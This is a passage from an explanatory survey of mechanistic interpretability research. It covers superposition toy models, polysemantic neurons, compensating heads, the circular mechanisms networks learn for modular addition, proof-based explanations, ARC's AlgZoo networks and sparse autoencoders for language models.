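| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, its overlap with the other two pushes their estimates below zero. The ReLU sets those estimates to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When two features are equally active, the network recovers each at half strength. If the second is much weaker than the first, its estimate is zero, and if all three are equally active, all three estimates are zero.

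The triangle works better than storing only two features when features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is on, at strength 1, with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features exactly and always estimating the third as p gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is one third. If features are on half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for storing two, but if they are on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller.

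Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds arrangements like this by itself. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

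The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance. Because the researchers had made up the features, they knew exactly what the network was being trained to store, which nobody knows for a language model.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the model without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs whose directions were negatives of each other.

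In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features arranged themselves into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the triangle this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Features in opposite pairs had half a dimension each, and those in pentagons two fifths. Changes from one arrangement to another were often sudden. The researchers also found that a small network could calculate absolute values for more inputs than it had neurons, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage.

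Superposition would make the weights misleading. In the triangle, the weight from feature 2 to the estimate of feature 1 is −0.5. A person reading it would conclude that feature 2 is evidence against feature 1, but the features are unrelated and the weight is a side effect of the packing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call weights like this a central issue for explaining a model in general and not just on one prompt. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so most of these weights have no effect. Avoiding these weights was the group's main reason for studying single prompts.

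The toy models show that superposition can happen in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues considered it "very unclear" which of their findings would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their set-up. In the toy network, any positive overlap between feature directions increases the loss, however small, while a real network may be able to ignore small overlaps. This difference could matter a lot, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

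In language models, the case for overlapping directions is strongest in the residual stream, which has far fewer entries than there are neurons adding to it. The case is weaker for the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts compression in the stream but argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Superposition remains an influential idea, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, build on it to connect AI interpretability with neuroscience.

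The original evidence from image models is now contested. It came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature among neurons that mainly did something else.

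Nick Cammarata, who had helped find that circuit, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and his collaborators had misread it. If the network had stored the car feature this way, a later layer should read the combination back out, and none does. Cammarata doesn't know of any other published circuit with the required structure. The essay is an informal working hypothesis. It also draws on a retrained image model and on disputed claims about language models, but the argument that no later layer reads the combination back out doesn't depend on them.

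### Why a neuron can seem to have several jobs

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Superposition is one possible explanation for this observation. Researchers kept confusing the two, which prompted the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemantic neurons are common. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

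Some of these neurons may be doing something simple along axes that nobody thought to look at. The essay's example is a network that multiplies two inputs. A natural way to do this with ReLUs is to approximate two squares and subtract them:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

If x is 3 and y is 2, then ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 = (25 − 1) / 4 = 6, the product of x and y. A neuron that helps approximate the first square depends on x + y, so it may fire when either input is large. Someone who varied one input at a time could easily conclude that the neuron had two separate functions. But there are only two features in two dimensions here, so nothing is in superposition, and rotating the axes to x + y and x − y makes the neurons easy to understand. If there were more features than dimensions, no rotation could separate them all.

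A neuron can also look polysemantic because it tracks one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. A commenter on the essay imagines someone who knows little physics examining a direction that tracks entropy. It responds to warmth and to two gases mixing, which seem unrelated to that person. Other mistakes come from the tools. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also seemed to respond to unrelated text. The next word in that text was often "boat", but an automated tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

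Cammarata adds another cause, recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends from one thing to related ones during training. One neuron started by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the network had put unrelated things together at random.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributes. The essay on polysemanticity does not demonstrate its alternatives to superposition in a real model, and it still attributes a substantial share of cases to superposition.

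### When other parts compensate

The example with neurons a and b showed that removing a part may change nothing even if the part matters. A similar effect in language models is called self-repair. The best-documented case is the backup heads in the task with Mary and John. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, but that removing the eight backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

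To check that the backups had kept the first drop small, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and kept the outputs of the heads their method had picked out from changing. The lead then dropped sharply.

Gong and colleagues proved that, before anything is removed, a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless part on any measure that examines parts one at a time. Their method measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But researchers must already know which heads to remove, so the method can't find the backups for a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

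The term "self-repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it doesn't. They propose that the compensating parts are counterweights that oppose the main part all the time, and that removing the main part just releases them. If λ is the strength of the main part's signal, a later part contributes

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative γ. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, for example, the part contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal disappears, without anything having switched on.

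Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. All 81 promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test responded in the same way, and all seven were counterweights.

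An ablation can therefore understate what a part adds. Suppose a part adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Removing the part also removes that response, so the lead falls by 3, which correctly measures the part's net effect but not the 5 it adds itself.

Counterweights may not account for everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten information-retrieving heads from a Pythia model, one after another. The heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less and less, as the counterweight theory predicts, but the net contribution from backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so that response seems to depend on other routes too.

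The evidence that compensation happens is much stronger than the evidence for what causes it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found compensation in a vision model that isn't a pure transformer, and showed that it depended on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a redundant mechanism can still be interpretable.

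### Low loss without a single algorithm

Training lowers the loss, which doesn't depend on how easily a person could understand the network. A network might therefore do well with a collection of rough rules, none of which is the algorithm a programmer would write.

A language model should assign a higher logit to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". One part of the model might match the verb to the nearest noun and raise the logit for "is". Another might match it to the first noun and raise the logit for "are", and a third might respond to common phrases with "keys". Each rule works in many sentences, and because their contributions to the logits add up, the combination could be right more often than any of them alone. The explanation that the model finds the subject and makes the verb agree with it would then be simple and predict most of the model's choices, but it would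 describe something the model never does.

Extra rules can keep lowering the training loss even after the model gets the answer right. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 3 higher, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.049. Another rule that widens the gap to 4 reduces the loss to about 0.018. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which can discourage duplication, but the resulting compact mechanism may still be hard to understand.

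We know that the usual loss doesn't reward legibility, but we are much less sure how far large models consist of rough rules, partly because researchers don't agree on where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) first treats circuits as units that compete during training, much as organisms do under natural selection, but later argues that this picture takes for granted the hard part, which is defining a circuit.

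In the extreme case, a network might have no meaningful features to find. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points to mathematical constructions in which a network works like a lookup table, using ReLUs to extract individual bits from its weights or input. These constructions often need extremely large or small weights, so training probably doesn't produce them. But a network could still conceivably do something similar, though less extreme, when it has to memorise a lot of data with no pattern in it.

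### Features that are not single directions

Most attempts to find features rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and combines features by adding them. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Linear probes can read many properties from activations, and adding a vector to a model's activations can steer its behaviour. There is also good reason to expect linear features, since networks consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so a later layer can read a direction with a single dot product.

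Some features need more than one direction, though. The days of the week repeat, so it makes sense to place them around a circle, with day k at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, about 0.62, and differ only in the second. Moving forward three days means rotating by three sevenths of a turn. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles like this for days and months in several language models. A method that looks only for single directions might report seven separate day features and miss the circle that makes this arithmetic possible.

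A circle still fits in a two-dimensional plane. Representations that aren't linear at all would be a bigger problem, but there is less evidence for them in large models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment by Conjecture, an AI safety company, in which multiplying the activations of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant changed what later layers represented. If direction alone determined meaning, the multiplication would only have made the same features stronger or weaker. The essay says that networks probably use some non-linear features, but that it is plausible most behaviour can be explained without them.

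A network might be hard to understand even if it represented every feature linearly, as a direction. A discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates whether features are linear from whether people can interpret them. A network could store familiar concepts in a complicated format, or use simple directions for concepts that nobody has a word for.

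## Which small networks have been explained completely?

Researchers come closest to fully explaining small networks trained on a single mathematical task. These networks have only one behaviour to explain, and researchers can usually test every input and know in advance what a correct algorithm has to compute. Even so, few of these networks have an explanation that meets a strict standard, and the best-known explanation has been revised and disputed.

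### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so for 100 and 21, which sum to 121, the right answer is 8. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network has a single block, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign.

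The network places the numbers around a circle, as some language models do with the days of the week, and adds their angles. It uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix supplies the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using the angle-addition formulas:

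cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over all the frequencies. The cosines are never more than 1, and they all equal 1 when c is the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 21 at frequency 14, cos(wa) is −0.768, sin(wa) is 0.640, cos(wb) is −0.802 and sin(wb) is −0.597. The formulas give cos(w(a + b)) ≈ 0.998 and sin(w(a + b)) ≈ −0.06. The right answer, 8, then scores 1, but the wrong answer 0 scores 0.998, so this frequency alone barely separates them. The other frequencies make the difference:

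| Frequency | c = 8 (right) | c = 0 | c = 105 | c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.712 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 | −0.367 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 | −0.651 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 | −0.692 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 | −0.969 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 | −1.97 |

(The totals give every frequency the same weight, which is only roughly true of the trained network.)

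### The evidence for this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues analysed the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding matrix, and later layers made significant use of only five of them. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size.

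Along each of those ten directions, either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) also explained over 90% of the variance in the MLP activations. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network depends on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73). They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and accuracy didn't change. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

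This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for most circuits in language models, but it doesn't cover the whole network. The formulas fitted the other 79 neurons less well. The explanation of how the network multiplies cosines was also incomplete. Two of the attention heads can multiply them, because each multiplies an attention weight that varies as a wave by a value vector that varies at the same frequency. Those heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so most of the multiplication must happen in the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons there but didn't derive how ReLUs produce the products.

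### How the mechanism formed

The network soon got every training example right but still failed on the other pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues see what was happening before the jump. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the logits, then measured the training loss with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing those frequencies raised the training loss more and more, so the network was coming to rely on them, although its test loss had hardly changed. Once this general mechanism had formed, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution,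 and test accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump. The researchers could not use these measurements to predict when the jump would happen.

### How simple neurons multiply

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing step in a stand-alone feed-forward network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. He, Wang and colleagues call the result a "full mechanistic interpretation". Each neuron's input weights follow a single wave, cos(wj + φ) for the number j, where φ is a shift called the phase. Its output weights follow a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

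The doubling makes sense if we work through the algebra. The trained network uses ReLUs, but the theory is simpler for neurons that square their input, and He and colleagues mainly analyse those. Such a neuron's activation is

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2cos²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

Multiplying this by the output weight for c, which is cos(wc + 2φ), gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

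The first term in the square brackets is the one needed to compute the answer. The other two are noise that depends on φ. No neuron computes the answer alone, but the neurons at each frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds up their outputs.

Because the factor in front depends on a − b, the sum over all frequencies has false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. They are about half as high as the peak at c = a + b, so the network still picks the right answer. He et al. call this sum a "flawed indicator function".

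They also explain why different runs end up with different frequencies. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and during training the one that happened to start out large and with its phases well aligned comes to dominate the others. For ReLU neurons, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from such waves with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

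Researchers have found similar mechanisms in less artificial settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that matches the predicted wave almost perfectly in a model trained on a longer arithmetic task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of the answer.

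### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can compute modular addition, like exclusive-or, in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, because a clock's hand adds hours in the same way. The networks with constant attention seemed to use a different algorithm, which the paper called the "pizza".

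The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. Doing this takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLUs are enough for an absolute value, as in the second exclusive-or network. The resulting scores are

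clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. A pizza network got 33% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91% with three.

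The extra factor also makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart from the outside. If the right answer's logit depends strongly on the difference between a and b, that suggests a pizza. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score called distance irrelevance, which was 0.17 for their typical pizza network and 0.85 for their typical clock. They then blended the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

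Networks mostly learned pizzas at low α and clocks at high α, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn a clock. Some networks appeared to mix both.

Many networks fitted neither description. The number embeddings formed clean circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work.

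Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, analysing all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Neurons in the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which had been thought typical of pizza networks. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

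The dispute also affects the original explanation of how the network arrives at the final sum of cosines, though the sum itself isn't in doubt. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that neurons in the first layer are best described as adding a wave in a to a wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had used formulas that included products of the two waves.

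Part of the disagreement is about how different two mechanisms must be to count as different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the geometry of the neurons' inputs, whereas distance irrelevance, an older score, compares the network's outputs. Researchers still use distance irrelevance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990, well inside the clock range. But its networks have separate weights for a and b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks depend little on a − b anyway, so a high score doesn't show that they use a clock.

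As with modular addition, researchers have disagreed about how networks trained on other groups work, even after finding an explanation that fitted the evidence well. A mathematical group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the ways of shuffling five cards, where one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda claimed that a general version of the modular-addition algorithm applies to all groups. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues instead used cosets to explain networks trained on shuffles. Cosets are blocks of related elements, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. Wilson Wu and colleagues then set out to unify the competing accounts and verify the result.

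### Turning an explanation into a proof

Requiring a proof makes an explanation harder to fudge. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding. If knowing the mechanism allows a much shorter proof, the explanation has captured something real about the network.

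Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. The head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give an integer one lower, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 10, 50, 49 and 3, it gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest logit.

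There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof analyzes where the network attends separately from how it copies. It checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, and uses the worst results to bound the rest. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that the errors do as much harm as possible.

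| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the route that skips attention | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The later proofs give much weaker bounds for the same networks. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations closer to the real mechanism gave better bounds.

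The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. In the matrix that determines attention, one component that matches the explanation is about 620 times larger than the next. The rest looks like noise that nobody has explained. A proof can't assume that this noise will cancel out, so it has to allow for the worst case at every step. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1. If they are independent, they typically add up to around 100 in either direction, but without a reason to think so, a proof has to allow for 10,000. A cruder bound on the noise lowered the proved accuracy to 0.0003%.

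This problem is likely to get worse in larger networks, which have more parts for errors to pass through. Researchers could remove the unexplained part of the modular-addition network and see the loss improve, but a proof about the original network has to account for that part.

### From ten parameters to 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, argues that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks for others to try to explain. The collection contains transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families that each do a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks loop, feeding their hidden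 activations back in as they read each number.

ARC has an unusual idea of an explanation: an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding because random sampling works well. For a network that is right about 95% of the time, testing 10,000 random inputs typically gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

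ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how surprising the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on are, then adds how surprising the network's accuracy still is given those facts. Each yes-or-no check adds one bit. The total should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters, two hidden neurons and a list of two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. Analysing it led ARC to a hand-built version that is always right. After reading x₀ and x₁, that version computes

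h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)
logit for position 0 = h₁ − h₂
logit for position 1 = h₂ − h₁

These two neurons also appear, in the opposite order, in the exclusive-or network that takes the difference between its inputs. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, this network's logits are 2 and −2, and it correctly picks position 0.

The trained version is slightly inaccurate. The difference between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four of the regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two they should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong on a sliver of inputs. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

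| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Status, according to ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

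The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC found clear roles for five of them. One keeps track of the largest number up to the previous step, and another computes how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each position in turn gives 9, 5 and 9. The lowest result comes from leaving out the largest number, so it shows where that number is, and its value, 5, is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

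But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The remaining 11 trained neurons have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC had a working algorithm for the task and a partial description of the network, but no estimate of the network's accuracy as good as one from sampling. Volunteers working on the problem soon found approximate descriptions of more neurons, but largely by observing the network's activity, and ARC wants the accuracy deduced from the weights.

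ARC regards this neuron-by-neuron work as a warm-up. It ultimately wants a general algorithm that produces such estimates for any network, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. It therefore calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". If the remaining problems can be solved, ARC hopes the method could describe the algorithms inside a model during training and flag signs of deception. It says that matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would already be a major breakthrough.

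## Can sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model computes with?

The researchers who explained the modular-addition networks knew what a correct algorithm had to compute, but nobody has a list of what a language model computes. If the superposition hypothesis is right, examining the model's neurons one at a time won't produce that list, because the features lie along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find those directions without specifying the features in advance.

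### Training a dictionary

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after one of the layers. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector x at every token. Then they train the autoencoder to copy these vectors:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder, which calculates how active each of m dictionary entries is. The second is the decoder, which adds up the entries' directions, d₁ to dₘ, in those amounts. (Papers usually call the entries "features" or "latents". "Entry" is safer here, since it is an open question whether they match the model's own features.)

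The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, so there are endless ways to copy x exactly. The loss therefore includes a penalty on activity:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce (3, 4) by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using the third direction alone.

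The penalty also makes active entries slightly too weak. For example, lowering the third entry from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, which lowers their total. Training could also shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without using fewer entries. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

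Several variants avoid the first problem. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes an encoder in which one part selects the active entries and another sets their strengths. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each entry and set anything below it to zero. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries. BatchTopK applies that limit across a whole batch, so the number of active entries can vary between tokens. Barez and colleagues find that no variant is best for every purpose. They also warn about dead entries, which almost never activate and can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

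None of these losses depends on what the model does with x afterwards, so a dictionary can score well in training without matching the model's computation.

### Naming the entries

A trained entry is a direction with a number but no name. Researchers name it by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages per entry. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini only the resulting description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry, and asked it to predict which ones did. The entry's automated interpretability score is the share of passages the second copy classified correctly.

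A high score means that the name predicts when the entry is active. As with a probe, testing whether the model uses the entry's direction requires an intervention, such as setting the entry to zero or steering, which adds a multiple of that direction to the residual stream.

### From one layer to whole model families

The method became popular after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. Many entries were much easier to describe than the neurons, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In the same year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*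 reported that dictionary entries scored higher on automated interpretability than directions found by other methods.

Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder, about as powerful as an MLP layer, because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself could not read. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

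In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-4. Since then, several groups have released large collections for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five of them, including its own:

| Collection | Models | Where the dictionaries apply | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
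| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP layers | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP layers | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP layers | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, MLP layers | JumpReLU |

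*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for every layer of seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models. Each dictionary has about 32,000 to 128,000 entries, with 50 or 100 active at a time. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the entries by activity, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. Anyone can look up entries from many of these collections on Neuronpedia, a website with more than 50 million searchable entries and other directions.

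### How much the copy misses

The copy x̂ is never perfect, and researchers usually report how much of the variance in the activations it explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this number can be. In many models, a few positions in the residual stream take on enormous values at certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. If that direction has a share w of the variance, then

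unexplained share = w × (share missed along it) + (1 − w) × (share missed elsewhere)

Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.89% of the variance lay along one direction, which the autoencoders copied almost perfectly. They missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, or about 0.04% of the total. In the other models, the autoencoders missed at least 12% of the variance outside the main direction.

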